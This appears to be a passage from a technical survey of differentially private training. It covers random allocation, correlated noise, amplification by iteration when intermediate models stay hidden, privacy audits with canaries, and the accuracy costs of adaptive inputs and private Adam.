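Several recent papers work on the remaining step, which is to calculate how much the T numbers reveal. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) develops a faster numerical method. Ordinary composition multiplies the likelihood ratios, while random allocation with k = 1 averages them. With σ = 1 and outputs 1.5 and −0.5 in two steps, the ratios are 2.72 and 0.37, and their average is 1.54. According to the paper, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings at the same noise and expected batch size, based on the most accurate analysis of the Gaussian mechanism.

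The method also works for other noise distributions, given a bound on what a single step reveals. A similar simulation extends the result to adaptive queries if this bound holds after every possible sequence of earlier outputs.

*Counting on Dummies* (2026) considers an observer who also sees a randomised count of the records in each batch. When both methods reveal these counts, random allocation is at least as private as Poisson sampling at a rate of about k/T, up to small terms. This result also starts from a bound on a single step, so using it for adaptive training requires the same condition.

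*Privacy Amplification Without Independence* examines the values of ε for which random allocation is at least as private as Poisson sampling. For Gaussian noise, these values are the same for fixed and adaptive queries because the simulation works for both random allocation and Poisson sampling. Under Poisson sampling, the simulation adds 1 to each number independently with probability q. The paper also notes that programs cap the batch size in practice. A cap needs care because a record that fills the last place in a batch may displace another, as in shuffling.

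### Random batches with correlated noise

Correlated noise makes the steps dependent again, even with Poisson sampling. In the two-step mechanism, the second release still contains half of g₁, so it depends on whether the first batch included the record. The adversary already has partial information about whether it did from the first output.

Pillutla and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the data into b blocks, taking the blocks in turn, and drawing a fresh Poisson sample from one block at each step. The matrix C must be banded, so that each gradient enters at most b consecutive rows of CG. By the time a record's block comes up again, the record's previous use no longer affects new releases. The run therefore splits into groups of b steps, each with only one draw that can include the record. Adaptive composition applies across these groups, so the amplified guarantee holds for adaptive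 gradients.

With 100,000 records, an expected batch size of 100, 2,000 steps and 10 blocks, a record has a 1% chance of selection in each of 200 steps, compared with a 0.1% chance in each of 2,000 steps under ordinary Poisson sampling. More blocks let noise cancel over longer periods but weaken the amplification. At large ε, the resulting guarantee can be worse than one that ignores sampling.

A 2024 method by Choquette-Choo, Ganesh, Steinke and Thakurta does not need a banded matrix. It uses **conditional composition**, which analyses each release with the earlier outputs fixed. Those outputs change the probability that earlier batches contained the record. The analysis bounds this probability except for rare outputs, which δ accounts for. Another method from the same year uses a different sampling scheme and estimates the privacy loss by Monte Carlo simulation.

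Pillutla and colleagues summarise both methods without stating whether they cover adaptive gradients. Fixing the earlier outputs is a natural way to handle adaptivity, but the bound on the probabilities must then hold for every way of choosing later gradients. The simulation for random allocation also does not settle whether adaptive gradients are covered, because with correlated noise a release may contain traces of several possible earlier uses, each in a different direction, and a single number per step cannot reproduce them all. Pillutla and colleagues consider it an open problem to find near-tight guarantees that are also efficient to compute for general correlated noise with sampling.

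## What changes when intermediate models stay hidden

In the adaptive game, the adversary sees every output, and therefore every intermediate model. Someone who downloads a finished model sees only the last one. A privacy guarantee that covered only that model might need less noise, so the game is arguably too strict. Theorems support this objection when the loss is convex, but for other losses, hiding the intermediate models may not help.

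### Later noise hides earlier records

In the two-step example, the first record is 0.8 or −0.8, and with σ = 5 each gradient gets noise of standard deviation 10. An adversary who sees the first noisy gradient has to tell apart two values that differ by 1.6, or 0.16 standard deviations. If the adversary sees only the model after step 2, the task is harder. The second step halves the gap between the two possible models, from 0.8 to 0.4, and adds fresh noise, so the noise in the final model has standard deviation 5.6. The gap is now only 0.07 standard deviations. (This calculation leaves out clipping. With records between −1 and 1, this loss doesn't need it, because replacing a record changes the gradient by at most 2 at every θ.)

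Feldman, Mironov and colleagues proved in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) that this happens whenever each training step is a contraction, meaning that it never moves two models farther apart. A gradient step is a contraction if the loss is convex, its gradient changes by at most M for each unit the model moves, and the learning rate is at most 2/M. Suppose also that no gradient is longer than 1, so clipping changes nothing.

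Compare two runs that differ only in the record used at step t, and let m be the number of steps from t to the end, including t itself. The changed record moves the model by at most 2η. After that, both runs apply the same contractions, so the gap cannot grow. We can split it into m parts of size 2η/m and let the noise of each step hide one part. That noise has standard deviation 2ση in the model, so hiding one part costs as much as a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/(mσ). The squares of these m values add up to 1/(mσ²), which gives a total of

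μ = 1/(σ√m).

Feldman and colleagues state the result in Rényi DP, so the final model has the same Rényi DP guarantee as a Gaussian mechanism with this μ. For one pass of 100 steps with σ = 5, μ is 0.02 for the first record and 0.2 for the last. The order of the records can be public, unlike the choice of batches in privacy amplification by sampling.

The last record gains nothing, because no later noise hides it. One remedy is to finish training on public records. With 99 of them, the last private record has μ = 0.02. Strong convexity helps much more, because every later step shrinks the gap. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) shows that the improvement becomes exponential in the number of later steps. With the loss and learning rate of the two-step example, ten later steps reduce a record's μ from 0.2 to about 0.0002, whereas the general convex bound gives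 0.06.

These results cover only the model at a final step fixed in advance. The theorem no longer applies if an engineer publishes whichever checkpoint does best on a public test set, because that choice depends on the intermediate models. Publishing the average of all the models can also lose the privacy gained by hiding them. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which the first k steps leave the model unchanged apart from noise, and each later step resets it to zero before adding noise. The last model then reveals nothing about the starting point, but the average still includes k models that depend on it. With a million steps and k = 100, a difference of one noise standard deviation at the start leaves a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations in the average. If no step had reset the model, the difference in the last model would be only 0.001 standard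 deviations.

The argument also requires independent noise at every step. Correlated noise is useful because less of it remains in the final model, but that leaves less noise to hide a record. Suppose the gradients don't depend on the model, and training runs for 100 steps with μ = 0.2 for the full sequence of outputs. For someone who sees only the final model, μ falls to 0.02 with independent noise, but only to 0.06 if each step cancels 90% of the previous step's noise.

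### A bound that stops growing

When training passes over the data many times, each record also appears near the end, and the original bound for hidden models keeps growing with the number of steps. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the true privacy loss eventually stops growing if the models stay within a bounded region. They assume that:

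- the loss is convex and smooth, with gradients of norm at most L,
- the learning rate η is small enough to make each step a contraction,
- each step uses a random batch and adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the average gradient,
- after each step, the program moves the model back to the nearest point of a convex set of diameter D if it has left that set.

For N records and n steps, the Rényi DP loss of order α is then at most a constant times

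α · L²/(N²s²) · min{n, DN/(Lη)}.

Up to DN/(Lη) steps, this grows in proportion to n, like earlier bounds. After that it stays the same, however long training continues.

The proof covers only the last k steps. However the two runs diverged before then, both models are still in the set, so they are at most D apart. The remaining privacy loss has two parts. The noisy gradients of the last k steps reveal something about the changed record, which contributes a loss proportional to kL²/(N²s²). The noise in those steps must also hide the gap of up to D, which adds a loss proportional to D²/(kη²s²). The first part grows with k and the second shrinks, and they balance at k = DN/(Lη). Altschuler and Talwar also show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, by constructing two datasets on which the models follow random walks, one of them biased.

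The limit can take a long time to reach. With 10,000 records, D = L = 1 and η = 0.5, reaching it takes about 20,000 steps, ignoring the constant. That is 20 passes over the data with batches of 10, or 200 passes with batches of 100. A shorter run gains nothing from this theorem. Under strong convexity, the limit grows only with the logarithm of N, and the models don't have to stay in a bounded set.

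Altschuler and Talwar think convexity is essential to this kind of argument. A non-convex loss can have several local minima. If two models are close together but on opposite sides of a ridge, training moves them toward different minima, which widens the gap between them instead of hiding it.

### A loss that remembers

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss that carries the information from every intermediate model into the last one. The model is a single number, and its digits serve as storage. At each step, the gradient does three things:

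1. **Read the model.** The nearest multiple of ten is a stored total. The remainder is the latest noisy output.
2. **Test the output.** Calculate the logarithm of how much more likely this output is with the changed record than without it.
3. **Store the result.** Move the model so that the stored total includes the new result and the old remainder disappears.

For example, a model at 31.4 contains a total of 30, which represents a log likelihood ratio of 0.03, and a latest output of 1.4. If that output adds 0.02 to the ratio, the next update moves the model to 50 plus new noise. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because many records each contribute a tiny part of the move. Apart from rounding, the final model contains the log likelihood ratio of the whole sequence of outputs, which is the best statistic for telling the two datasets apart.

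Annamalai checked the construction with an audit, which involves training many times with and without a particular record, having an attacker guess which runs included it, and converting the attacker's error rates into an estimate of ε. The dataset was ten billion zeros, with or without one additional record equal to 1. After 5,000 runs on each version, the ε estimated from the final model matched the proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. Some estimates were slightly above the proved value, which can happen because they don't include a margin for sampling error.

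The construction rules out any general theorem that hiding intermediate models improves privacy for every loss. DP-SGD's usual guarantee needs only clipped gradients, but a stronger guarantee for hidden models must assume some further property of the loss. The loss in the construction is artificial, and nobody would choose it for training. Ordinary networks may have the needed property, but Annamalai leaves this open.

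Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, found a limit to this kind of memory. They used a simpler loss with a single ridge. The changed record affects only the first step, and afterwards the other records push the model away from the ridge, up on one side and down on the other. When the batch was large relative to the noise, their test detected the record as well after 25 steps as after one. With a small batch, the noise sometimes carried the model back over the ridge, and the measured ε fell but levelled off above zero. For convex losses, it can keep falling towards zero.

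Annamalai's construction also needs large batches, so small batches may provide some extra privacy even when the loss is not convex. Cebere and colleagues also doubt that one data point could influence the gradients of all the others as strongly in a commonly used network. Engineers cannot yet use either point to report a smaller ε.

Federated learning normally sends the intermediate models to the participating phones, which Feldman and colleagues note their method does not allow. An organisation that holds all the data can keep its checkpoints secret, but if it trains a deep network, the theorems that assume convexity do not apply.

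### Audits with different kinds of access

Many audits convert error rates through Gaussian DP. By the definition of μ-GDP, an attacker with false alarm rate α and miss rate β shows that

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

Because the rates come from a limited number of runs, auditors usually replace them with cautious upper limits before using the formula.

Cebere and colleagues review how earlier results depended on what the attacker could do. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues compared an attacker who could only query the final model with others who could poison the data, see intermediate models or insert gradients. Only an attacker who controlled the whole process, including the dataset and the order of the batches, reached the proved ε. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues nearly reached it with an attacker who inserted gradients and saw the intermediate models but did not control the dataset. In both years,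 their tests of the final model alone, which used an ordinary training image with a false label, fell well short of the proved ε.

This gap could mean that hiding the models protects privacy or that the mislabelled image is a weak test. To find out, Cebere and colleagues kept the models hidden and strengthened the test. Their attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training, each with all its allowed length in the same coordinate, and checks after training how far that coordinate has moved. They trained 5,000 models for each experiment, using two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a 68-parameter network on housing data.

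When the attacker inserted a gradient at every step, the measured ε matched the proved value on CIFAR-10. Hiding the intermediate models therefore gives no extra privacy to a record that every step uses. If the other gradients barely affect the chosen coordinate, the inserted gradients add up to n after n steps, in units of the clip norm, while the standard deviation of the independent noise grows to σ√n. Their ratio, √n/σ, is the same μ that adaptive composition gives when the attacker sees every step. In the small network, the other gradients interfered more, so the attacker had to simulate training first to find a coordinate they barely affected. The measured ε then nearly matched the proved value.

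Cebere and colleagues also inserted the gradient only every 5 or every 25 steps, in longer runs with the same proved guarantee. The measured values no longer reached the proved ε, and the gap was larger with 25 steps than with 5. If the other gradients do not depend on the inserted ones, the noise from the steps in between lowers μ by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2 or √25 = 5. The privacy proof cannot include this reduction, because a loss with a ridge could make the other gradients depend on the inserted ones.

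More recent audits need far fewer runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audits a single run by inserting 5,000 test records, called canaries, each with a gradient in its own coordinate. It assumes full access to the noisy gradients. On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, each canary takes part in about 205 of 2,500 steps. Its contributions add up to about 205, against noise of standard deviation 131, so the totals with and without the canary are about 1.56 standard deviations apart. Earlier methods for auditing a single run turned each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess and measured ε values of 3.3 and 4.7. *Let's Ask Gauss* fits normal distributions to the scores instead and measures 6.65.

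They also introduced three mistakes into the training program, each of which left the claimed ε at 8.

| Program | True ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clip norm | 21.98 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 9.78 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 16.16 |

All three faulty programs gave measurements above 8, which is strong evidence that the claim is wrong. The confidence level depends on the scores being close to normally distributed, and Agrawal and colleagues checked this against simulations.

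### What a low measurement can show

An audit gives a lower bound on the privacy loss, so it can disprove a claimed guarantee but cannot prove a stronger one. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, where they audited final models using canaries that were ordinary inputs to the network, such as altered or mislabelled images. They trained 400 models for each audit, half with the canary and half without. They also tested a version of DP-SGD with a filter that regularly drops the records with the largest gradients in each class, up to about 10% of the training set. They prove that the filter leaves the guarantee unchanged, so the proved ε is 10 in every case below.

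| Canary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST | MNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the classifier | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image built along the direction of least variation in the data | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

The filter reduces accuracy only slightly, and it removes most of what these tests can detect because canaries are unusual records with large gradients. This could help protect against similar attacks, but it does not show that the true ε is near zero. Modi and colleagues say that either the true privacy loss is smaller than the theory predicts or the field needs stronger tests.

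They also describe a stronger test that exposed a privacy leak. HAMP, an earlier defence without a privacy proof, hides how confident a model is in its predictions. An attack that used only the predicted labels still identified 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries in the training data at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

The number of runs also limits the result. Even if an attacker made no mistakes in 200 runs with the canary and 200 without, each error rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, and a direct calculation would certify an ε of only about 4. Modi and colleagues therefore extrapolate along a Gaussian curve and choose the best of many thresholds, as earlier audits did. This usually raises the estimates, so excessive caution does not explain the low values in the table, but it also means the estimates are no longer strict lower bounds.

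According to Modi and colleagues, there has been relatively little work so far on auditing correlated noise. The 2026 audit by Agrawal and colleagues includes two correlated-noise mechanisms, the binary tree and the square-root factorization, in single-pass training on CIFAR-10 with 128 steps and 5,000 canaries. A good test must combine all the traces that a canary leaves in later outputs. In the tree, each gradient is part of eight noisy nodes, so the test adds up all eight. Using only one node would give about a third of the true μ.

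These canaries have gradients fixed in advance, so the audit can miss a failure that occurs only when inputs depend on earlier outputs. The noise that looks Gaussian but has a weak direction would probably pass the audit, because a canary in a fixed coordinate would almost never line up with that direction.

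## What adaptivity costs in accuracy

Adaptive inputs can make a private algorithm less accurate in two ways. It may need more noise to stay private when inputs depend on its outputs. Or it may stay private with the same noise but give worse answers, because whoever chooses the inputs can react to the noise already released.

Running sums with Gaussian noise avoid both losses of accuracy. By the Gaussian transfer theorem, the same noise gives the same μ on fixed and adaptive streams. The error in each running sum is also the same, even if an attacker chooses the gradients, because the error is a combination of noise vectors with weights fixed before training. Adaptivity can even help training, because if noise pushes the model away from the minimum of a convex loss, later gradients pull it back.

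Other tasks have no such theorem, so they need a separate definition of accuracy. Jain and colleagues call an algorithm accurate on adaptive streams if its largest error over all n steps stays below a given bound with probability at least 2/3, whatever adaptive process chooses the inputs.

### A large gap that adaptivity does not cause

Suppose a health agency receives one patient record at a time, listing which of d medical conditions the patient has. After each record, it publishes the number of cases of the most common condition so far. If it published this number only once, at the end, noise of order 1/ε would be enough. Publishing it after every record is much harder. Jain and colleagues prove that when d is large, every (ε, δ)-DP algorithm has an error of at least about

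(n/ε²)^(1/3),

up to logarithmic factors. For a million records and ε = 1, this is about 100 cases instead of one. Under pure DP, the error is at least about √(n/ε), or 1,000 cases. Counting a single condition is far easier, because the binary tree keeps the error of every running count down to a power of log n.

The proof uses only streams fixed in advance, so no input depends on an earlier output. It is easiest to follow for a related task, where the agency publishes the name of the most common condition instead of the number of cases. The conditions are divided into blocks. The stream starts with the real patients, followed by many dummy patients who have every condition in the first block. The most common condition must now be in that block, so an accurate algorithm has to output the condition in the block that is most common among the real patients. The stream then adds equally many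 dummies who have every condition outside the block, so that all conditions have the same number of dummies, and the process repeats with the second block. One long stream therefore makes the algorithm answer many separate questions about the same real patients.

A simple algorithm nearly reaches this bound, even on adaptive streams. It computes a fresh noisy answer every k steps and repeats it in between. There are two sources of error:

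- **Old answers.** At most k records arrive before the next update, so the published number is out of date by at most k.
- **Noise.** A record can affect all n/k updates, so each update needs noise of order √(n/k)/ε.

The two errors are equal when the algorithm updates every k = (n/ε²)^(1/3) steps. With a million records and ε = 1, it updates every 100 steps and both errors are about 100. The privacy of the updates follows from adaptive composition, and the two error bounds hold for any records. When d is small, running a binary tree for each condition is better, and this also works on adaptive streams.

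The lower bounds for fixed streams therefore match the errors of algorithms for adaptive streams, up to logarithmic factors. The factor of about n^(1/3) in the error comes from publishing continually instead of once.

### A task that adaptive inputs make much harder

Jain and colleagues left open whether any task is much harder on adaptive streams than on fixed ones. Bun and colleagues constructed such a task in 2026. The task involves vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1. The correlation of two such vectors is their inner product divided by their length d. It is 1 if the vectors are equal and 0 if they agree in exactly half their entries.

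The task has two phases. First, d people each contribute one secret bit, 1 or −1, which together form a vector b. After that, people arrive one at a time, each contributing a whole vector v. After each arrival, the algorithm must release a vector y of length d that meets two conditions:

1. The correlation of y with b is α, to within α²/100.
2. For every v received so far, the correlation of y with v is α times the correlation of b with v, also to within α²/100.

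With α = 0.1, y must agree with b in about 55% of entries and have almost no correlation with a vector v that is unrelated to b. If v is correlated with b, y may be correlated with v a tenth as strongly.

On fixed streams, randomised response solves this task. The algorithm copies each secret bit correctly with probability (1 + α)/2, flips it otherwise, and releases the resulting vector y at every step. This is pure DP with

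ε = ln((1 + α)/(1 − α)),

which is about 0.2 for α = 0.1. Repeating y costs no more privacy because it reveals nothing new.

The accuracy comes from averaging over many entries. If v was fixed before the algorithm drew y, the correlation of y with v has exactly the right mean, and the random deviations of the d entries mostly cancel. By a standard inequality, the probability of missing the target for a given v is at most 2 · exp(−α⁴d/20,000). With α = 0.1 and ten billion secret bits, this is about 4 × 10⁻²², so a single y is enough for more than 10¹⁹ vectors with a total failure probability below 1%. With twice as many bits, it is enough for more than 10⁴¹.

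An adaptive adversary can make this algorithm give a wrong answer by sending the algorithm's first output, y, back as the next vector. If the algorithm releases y again, y has correlation 1 with a vector the algorithm has received, but the second condition allows only about α · α = 0.01. The algorithm remains private because pure DP carries over to adaptive streams.

Any other algorithm faces the same attack. The adversary sends every output back as the next input, so each new output must have a correlation of only about α² with each earlier one, the same as between two independent runs of randomised response. An accurate algorithm therefore has to release new information about b at every step.

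### Recovering the secret bits by majority vote

After k steps, the adversary guesses each secret bit by a majority vote over the k outputs. Bun, Steinke and Ullman (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind*, prove that this works for a similar task. Their argument has four steps:

1. **Average the outputs.** For each person i, let Wᵢ be the average of the k output entries for that person, multiplied by the secret bit bᵢ. The vote is right whenever Wᵢ is positive.
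2. **Find the mean.** Every output has correlation of about α with b, so the mean of Wᵢ over all people is about α.
3. **Bound the variance.** The mean of Wᵢ² is the average correlation over all pairs of outputs. It is at most about 1/k + α², where 1/k comes from pairing each output with itself. Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of at most about 1/k.
4. **Count the errors.** A wrong vote requires Wᵢ to be at least α below its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens for at most a fraction 1/(kα²) of people.

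With k = 100/α², at most about 1% of the votes are wrong. The small tolerances in the task raise this limit to about 5%. Bun and colleagues claim only that at least 89% of the bits are guessed correctly, but their proof gives a correlation above 0.89 between the guesses and the true bits, so at least 94.5% of the guesses are right.

To turn this into a privacy violation, the adversary picks one of the d people at random and issues its challenge there, with the bit 1 for one side and −1 for the other. The algorithm cannot distinguish this person from the others, so the vote recovers the challenge bit about as often as any other bit. If the algorithm is accurate with probability at least 99%, the adversary identifies the side more than 90% of the time, but (1/5, 1/20)-DP limits any adversary to about 57%. An algorithm with this privacy guarantee therefore cannot remain accurate for more than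 about 100/α² steps, however many secret bits there are. For α = 0.1, the limit is about 10,000 steps, compared with more than 10¹⁹ on a fixed stream of the same kind.

An algorithm can delay the failure by running randomised response afresh at every step. This keeps it accurate, but each run uses up some of the privacy budget. For a similar task, Bun, Steinke and Ullman note in *Make Up Your Mind* that fresh runs last for on the order of 1/α² steps, so the limit for that task is tight up to a constant factor.

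The task is artificial because a vector with such a precise, weak correlation to private data has no obvious use, and the example with α = 0.1 needs more secret bits than there are people alive. Bun and colleagues list finding a "more natural" problem as an open question. Their result proves that no general theorem can extend both privacy and accuracy to adaptive streams, even for pure DP, but it gives no reason to expect that adaptivity reduces the accuracy of running sums.

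### Learning from experts

Prediction from experts also becomes harder when the inputs are adaptive. In each round of this problem, an algorithm chooses one of d experts and then learns every expert's loss for that round. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. The losses are the private data. For example, each round could concern one patient, and each expert could be a rule for choosing a treatment.

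Without privacy, the best achievable regret grows like √n over n rounds, whether or not the losses depend on the algorithm's earlier choices. In *Private Online Prediction from Experts*, Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2022) prove that, with privacy, the best achievable regret does depend on whether the losses adapt to those choices. The table gives their regret bounds for approximate DP, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. The last row is a lower bound on the regret of any private algorithm, as stated in *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025).

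| How the losses arise | Regret |
|---|---|
| Drawn independently from one distribution | √(n · log d) + (log d)/ε |
| Fixed in advance | √(n · log d) + n^(1/3) · (log d)/ε |
| Chosen after seeing earlier outputs | Proportional to n, if ε ≤ 1/√n |

For a million rounds, 100 experts and ε = 1, the first term is about 2,100. The privacy term is about 5 for losses drawn from one distribution and 460 for losses fixed in advance, so privacy adds little to the total in either case.

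At ε = 1/√n, the regret bound for losses fixed in advance grows like n^(5/6), so the regret per round still shrinks slowly towards zero. Against an adaptive adversary, the regret per round cannot shrink to zero. But with a million rounds, this lower bound applies only when ε is at most 0.001, which is far stricter than the guarantees of most private training runs.

Asi and colleagues also find that only approximate DP can reach the non-private rate of √n against adaptive adversaries. Adaptivity therefore reduces accuracy more under pure DP, even though pure DP is the guarantee that always carries over to adaptive streams.

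Regret adds up losses over the whole run, whereas Jain and colleagues require every output to be accurate. This difference may be why Bun and colleagues still call their own separation the first explicit one for continual release.

### Questions chosen on the fly

Accuracy can also suffer when the data stay fixed but the questions change. An analyst might first ask how income varies by region and then ask about whichever region stands out. Bun, Steinke and Ullman compare three settings:

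- **Offline.** The algorithm sees all the questions before answering any.
- **Online.** The questions are fixed in advance, but the algorithm must answer each one before seeing the next.
- **Adaptive.** Each question may depend on earlier answers.

If the analyst may ask for the fraction of people with any property at all, the three settings are essentially equally hard in the worst case, but they differ greatly for some restricted families of questions. In one family from the paper, each question reveals the answers to all earlier ones, but not the other way round. An offline algorithm can use this to answer exponentially many questions, while an online algorithm can answer only about N² questions for N people. As with the health agency, this gap comes from having to answer immediately.

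A more practical family of questions is what fraction of people earn at most some amount. Under pure DP, data from N people is enough to answer exponentially many of these questions offline, but only about N online. The proof of the online limit uses binary search, which lets an analyst find an approximate median among half a billion possible incomes with about 30 questions. A pure DP algorithm can be this precise only if N is large enough. On the datasets that make this hard, the analyst can predict every step of the search, so the questions could be fixed in advance. Approximate DP removes the exponential gap. Bun, Steinke and Ullman give an approximate DP algorithm that answers exponentially many of these questions, even when they are chosen adaptively.

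They could separate the online and adaptive settings only with their artificial vector task. They left open whether adaptivity greatly reduces accuracy for ordinary statistical questions. Two papers from 2026 largely settle this for large datasets.

### Reusing noise safely

If all the questions are known in advance, an algorithm can often do best by releasing some well-chosen noisy statistics and combining them into answers, as correlated noise mechanisms do for running sums. *Online Matrix Factorization, Online Private Query Release, and Online Discrepancy Minimization* (Nikolov, Tang and Ullman, 2026) shows how to build this kind of scheme, called a factorization, as the questions arrive. For each new question, the algorithm adds new noisy statistics if necessary, then computes the answer from everything released so far. If the questions are fixed in advance but revealed one at a time,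 its error is within logarithmic factors of the error of the best factorization chosen with all the questions known.

Their privacy guarantee also holds for adaptive questions, because every statistic gets fresh Gaussian noise and the answers are post-processing, but their accuracy guarantee does not. For example, a mechanism might release 10,000 counts, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and an analyst might then ask for a weighted sum of the counts in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are fixed in advance, the error in the sum has standard deviation 1. But an analyst who already knows the true counts can subtract them from the released counts to find the noise, then choose each weight's sign to match it. The errors then add up to about 80 instead of partly canceling.

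An accuracy guarantee for adaptive questions has to hold for every dataset and every way of choosing questions. That includes questions chosen by an analyst who already knows the true counts, even though such an analyst has no need to ask. Running sums avoid this problem because their weights are fixed before the noise is drawn.

Nikolov and Tang (2026), in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries*, then restored accuracy for adaptive questions. Their algorithm uses the same online factorization but does not compute every answer from old noise. It keeps a public guess of the private statistics and handles each question as follows:

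1. **Test the guess.** A noisy test checks whether the guess gives a good enough answer. If it does, the algorithm publishes that answer.
2. **Correct the guess.** Otherwise, the algorithm publishes a fresh noisy answer and adjusts the guess to match it.
3. **Set the direction aside.** The algorithm works in layers, each responsible for some directions in the space of statistics. After a correction, the corrected direction moves to the next layer, so the current layer never has to correct it again.

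An analyst can still look for questions on which the guess is bad, but the test detects them. In effect, only corrections use up the privacy budget. Each layer handles far fewer directions than the one before, so the number of layers grows only logarithmically.

The resulting error is within logarithmic factors of the best offline factorization, which is nearly optimal among all private algorithms when the dataset is large. For large datasets, the offline, online and adaptive settings therefore differ by at most logarithmic factors. Nikolov and Tang prove that an online algorithm must sometimes do worse than an offline one by a factor of about √(log U)/log log U, where U is the number of possible records. This loss occurs even when the questions are fixed in advance, so adaptivity does not cause it.

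Logarithmic factors can be large in practice. The bound for the online factorization includes (log U)³, which is about 2,600 for a million possible records, before any constants. The gap between adaptive and offline accuracy is also wider for small datasets. Nikolov and colleagues have a separate algorithm for small datasets that handles adaptive questions, but on the easiest sets of questions its error shrinks like N^(−2/3), compared with 1/N for the best offline algorithms.

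### Optimisers that rescale the gradients

Some optimisers also set weights during training. Adam, which is widely used to train language models, keeps a running average of the squared gradient in each coordinate and divides the update by the square root of that average. Coordinates with small gradients therefore get larger learning rates. Engineers call Adam an adaptive optimiser for this reason, but this sense of "adaptive" is unrelated to adaptive streams.

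The simplest way to make Adam private is to pass it the noisy gradients unchanged. Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025), in *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, point out that this is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee of the noisy gradients still holds, whether the noise is independent or correlated. However, this approach reduces accuracy in two ways.

The first is that Adam squares the noise along with the gradients. Suppose the noise on the average gradient has standard deviation 0.01 in every coordinate, as in the earlier example with batches of 1,000. Squaring it adds about 0.0001 to every average of squares. If typical gradients are 0.001 in one coordinate and 0.0001 in another, Adam without noise would give the second coordinate a learning rate ten times as high as the first. With the noise, the two learning rates differ by only about 0.5%, so most of the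 benefit of Adam is lost.

The second part of the accuracy loss arises with correlated noise. An engineer optimises the noise cancellation before training, assuming the gradients' weights are known, but Adam's weights depend on noisy gradients that do not exist yet. The earlier two-step mechanism, which subtracts half of the first step's noise at the second step, assumes equal learning rates. If Adam makes the second learning rate four times as high in some coordinate, the correction is twice the original noise, which leaves the same amount of noise with the opposite sign. The run's μ is unchanged, but the noise design no longer suits the optimiser. The best design would also differ between coordinates.

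One remedy is to rescale the gradients before adding noise. The program divides each record's gradient by Adam's scale from the previous step, clips it, adds noise and then multiplies by the same scale. When Adam divides by its new scale, the two scales almost cancel. In a typical setting, the running average of squared gradients that determines the scale keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, so even a squared gradient ten times the average changes the scale by only about 0.45%. The noise in the updates is then nearly the same in every coordinate and at every step, and Ganesh and colleagues argue that a noise-cancellation scheme designed for plain SGD should work about as well here.

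This remedy relies on the privacy guarantee for adaptive streams, because the program rescales the gradients according to earlier noisy outputs before passing them to the mechanism. Even a fixed sequence of raw gradients therefore becomes an adaptive stream. Clipping after the rescaling keeps the sensitivity the same, so the remedy needs no extra noise.

Ganesh and colleagues compared several private versions of Adam by training TinyBERT, a language model with a few million trainable parameters, to predict text. Most versions designed to correct for noise in Adam's running average of squared gradients did worse than simply passing noisy gradients to Adam. In large models, this correction leaves many of the averages close to zero or negative, which can make the learning rates for those parameters far too high. Only the version that rescaled gradients before adding noise did better than the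 uncorrected version.
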